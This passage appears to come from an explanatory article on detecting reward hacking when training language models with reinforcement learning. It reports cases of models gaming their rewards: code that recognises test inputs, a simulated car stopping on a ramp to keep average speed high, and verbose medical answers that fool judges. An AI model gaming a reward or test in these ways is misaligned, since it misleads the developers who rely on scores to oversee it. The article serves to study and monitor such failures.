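Lamparth and colleagues count any change in the other feature as a shift, so confidence falls here even with substitution. Confidence would rise if $\rho_C$ were negative.

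The theorem applies only if the audited answers come from a different distribution than the starting model's. Public benchmarks of reward models usually meet this condition, but a developer who samples the starting model can measure both correlations. In principle, the developer could also predict the trained model's behaviour by weighting each sampled answer by $e^{R/\beta}$. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that the estimate is unreliable if training concentrates on answers the starting model rarely gives.

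A sample of the starting model's answers can miss a rare exploit that becomes common after training. Suppose one answer in 100,000 uses an exploit that scores $10\beta$ more than every other answer. Training multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it appears in 18% of the trained model's answers. A sample of 3,000 answers from the starting model has a 97% chance of containing no example of it.

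Under a second theorem, developers can distinguish the outcomes by measuring the true reward and the other unwanted features on models trained with and without the repair. The theorem follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes. Few developers make these measurements, however. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such repairs, and none reported enough evidence to establish that the repair had succeeded.

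### A length penalty with a side effect

Lamparth and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was a reward model's score minus 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs for each penalty. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA requires free-form answers.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
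| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became less accurate and slightly more confident on TriviaQA. A team that checked only length and MMLU would have missed this and called the penalty a success. The comparison with unpenalised training shows that the penalty caused the change on TriviaQA. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy with the largest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

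The cause of the drop in accuracy is also less certain than the drop itself. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discouraged hedging and that reward models tend to favour confident answers. They didn't measure whether the trained model's reward depended more on confidence. Accuracy may have fallen for another reason, such as learning to be brief directly reducing it.

A second experiment tested two published corrections for length bias by using five reward models to select the best of several answers. One correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts pooled together. Within prompts, however, four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one. The pooled figure would therefore have been misleading for GRPO training.

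### Failures that appear in more capable models

A reward can also work for one model and fail for a more capable one. Pan and colleagues trained networks on their nine faulty rewards, varying network size by factors of 100 to 10,000. For four of the nine, the true reward fell sharply when the agent switched to a different strategy.

One of these agents controlled a car merging onto a highway. The aim was to shorten the average commute, but the reward measured average speed. With smaller networks, the car merged and slowed the other traffic a little. With larger ones, it stopped on the ramp. This kept the average speed high because the more numerous cars on the highway didn't have to slow down, but the stopped car made no progress. An audit of the smaller networks' driving would not have found this behavior.

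Larger networks didn't always do worse. In a video game, rewarding a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible also raised the game score, and larger networks tended to earn both more reward and a higher score. These agents were tiny by current standards, so a developer can't use the results to predict when a language model will change strategy, but they are a reason to repeat the audit before using an old reward function with a larger model or a much longer run.

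### Faults to look for during training

A correctness test may accept a kind of wrong answer that the starting model never writes, such as a program that recognises the test inputs. Independent labels won't reveal the fault before training, because the sample contains no such answers to label. During training, the developer can compare the reward for passing with accuracy on a second, hidden set of tests. If the reward rises and the accuracy doesn't, as happened with Verma's search agent, the developer should read the highest-scoring answers.

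*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) measures this directly by disabling the loophole and testing the trained model again. It counts a model as reward hacking if, during training, answers that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones, or if accuracy falls below half the starting model's. Hacking started at different times in different runs, so one good result early in training is weak evidence that the model won't start hacking later.

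A model can also lose a quality that no component measures. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical criteria raised its rubric coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score on physicians' criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers had become four times as long, but shortening them by 42% didn't restore the score. The physicians' criteria revealed the loss because they measured different things, such as whether the answer clearly stated the need for emergency care. A developer should therefore keep some criteria out of the reward and track features such as length and stated confidence.

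New phrasing can fool a judge that was reliable on the starting model's answers. In the same study, a judge from the training judge's model family accepted answers that another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected. This happened on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and nearly half afterwards. Scoring later versions of the model with a judge from another family would reveal such a change.

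The second judge can't show which verdict is right, though. On science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model's answers in 1% of comparisons and another preferred them in 90%. People need to read some of the answers the judges disagree on.

Shares also change as components saturate, which happens when nearly every answer earns them. Suppose no program in the coding example passes, similarity has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the only other component that varies is whether the program runs, which is unrelated to similarity. If 61% of programs run, similarity accounts for 19% of the variance in the total reward. Its share rises to 35% when 88% run and to 85% when 99% run. The developer can detect this change by recalculating the shares on later versions of the model.

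Saturation can also weaken the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In this example, the standard deviation of the total reward falls from about 0.14 to 0.06. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so each remaining point of reward counts about twice as much relative to the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues describe a similar effect in PPO when developers rescale the rewards in each batch.

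All these measurements can use one fixed set of held-out prompts. With 200 prompts and eight answers to each, each measurement takes 1,600 rollouts. In a run with 8,192 rollouts per step, measuring every 50 steps would add about 0.4% to the number of rollouts, plus the work of judging and reading the answers. The developer should save each measured version of the model, because a sudden change in strategy may come without warning, and returning to an earlier version may be the only remedy.

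Lamparth and colleagues note that monitoring a list of features can establish only that there was "no substitution within the measured panel". If developers repeatedly adjust the reward to improve the held-out scores, those scores also become targets and are less useful as a test.

### Is a partial check still worth its cost?

Despite these limits, a check can be useful without finding every fault. If an answer scores too high, the reward function has a real fault, whatever distribution the answer came from. Finding even one serious fault before a training run can justify the effort of doing all the checks.

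*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly supports this. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the weighted-sum reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The incentive to add material and neglect the main decision could therefore be measured before training. But the researchers chose edits that resembled what trained models do, and an auditor who hadn't seen a trained model might not have thought of them.

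Scores calculated before training also appear to predict results, though imperfectly. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome when the reward models were used to choose the best of several answers, and 0.61 when they were used to train a model with PPO. In another experiment they cite, the reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy of four produced the worst trained model, although the four results were within 1.2 points of each other. A developer can use such scores to help reject a bad reward, but they are a poor way to choose between two good ones.

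The reply is therefore right about the value of a failed check, but a passed check justifies much less confidence. A team may treat a clean audit as a reason to skip monitoring, which would be most dangerous when a language model judges the answers, because the audit covers only the phrasings it tested. In that case, more of the effort should go into a short trial run and measurements during training.
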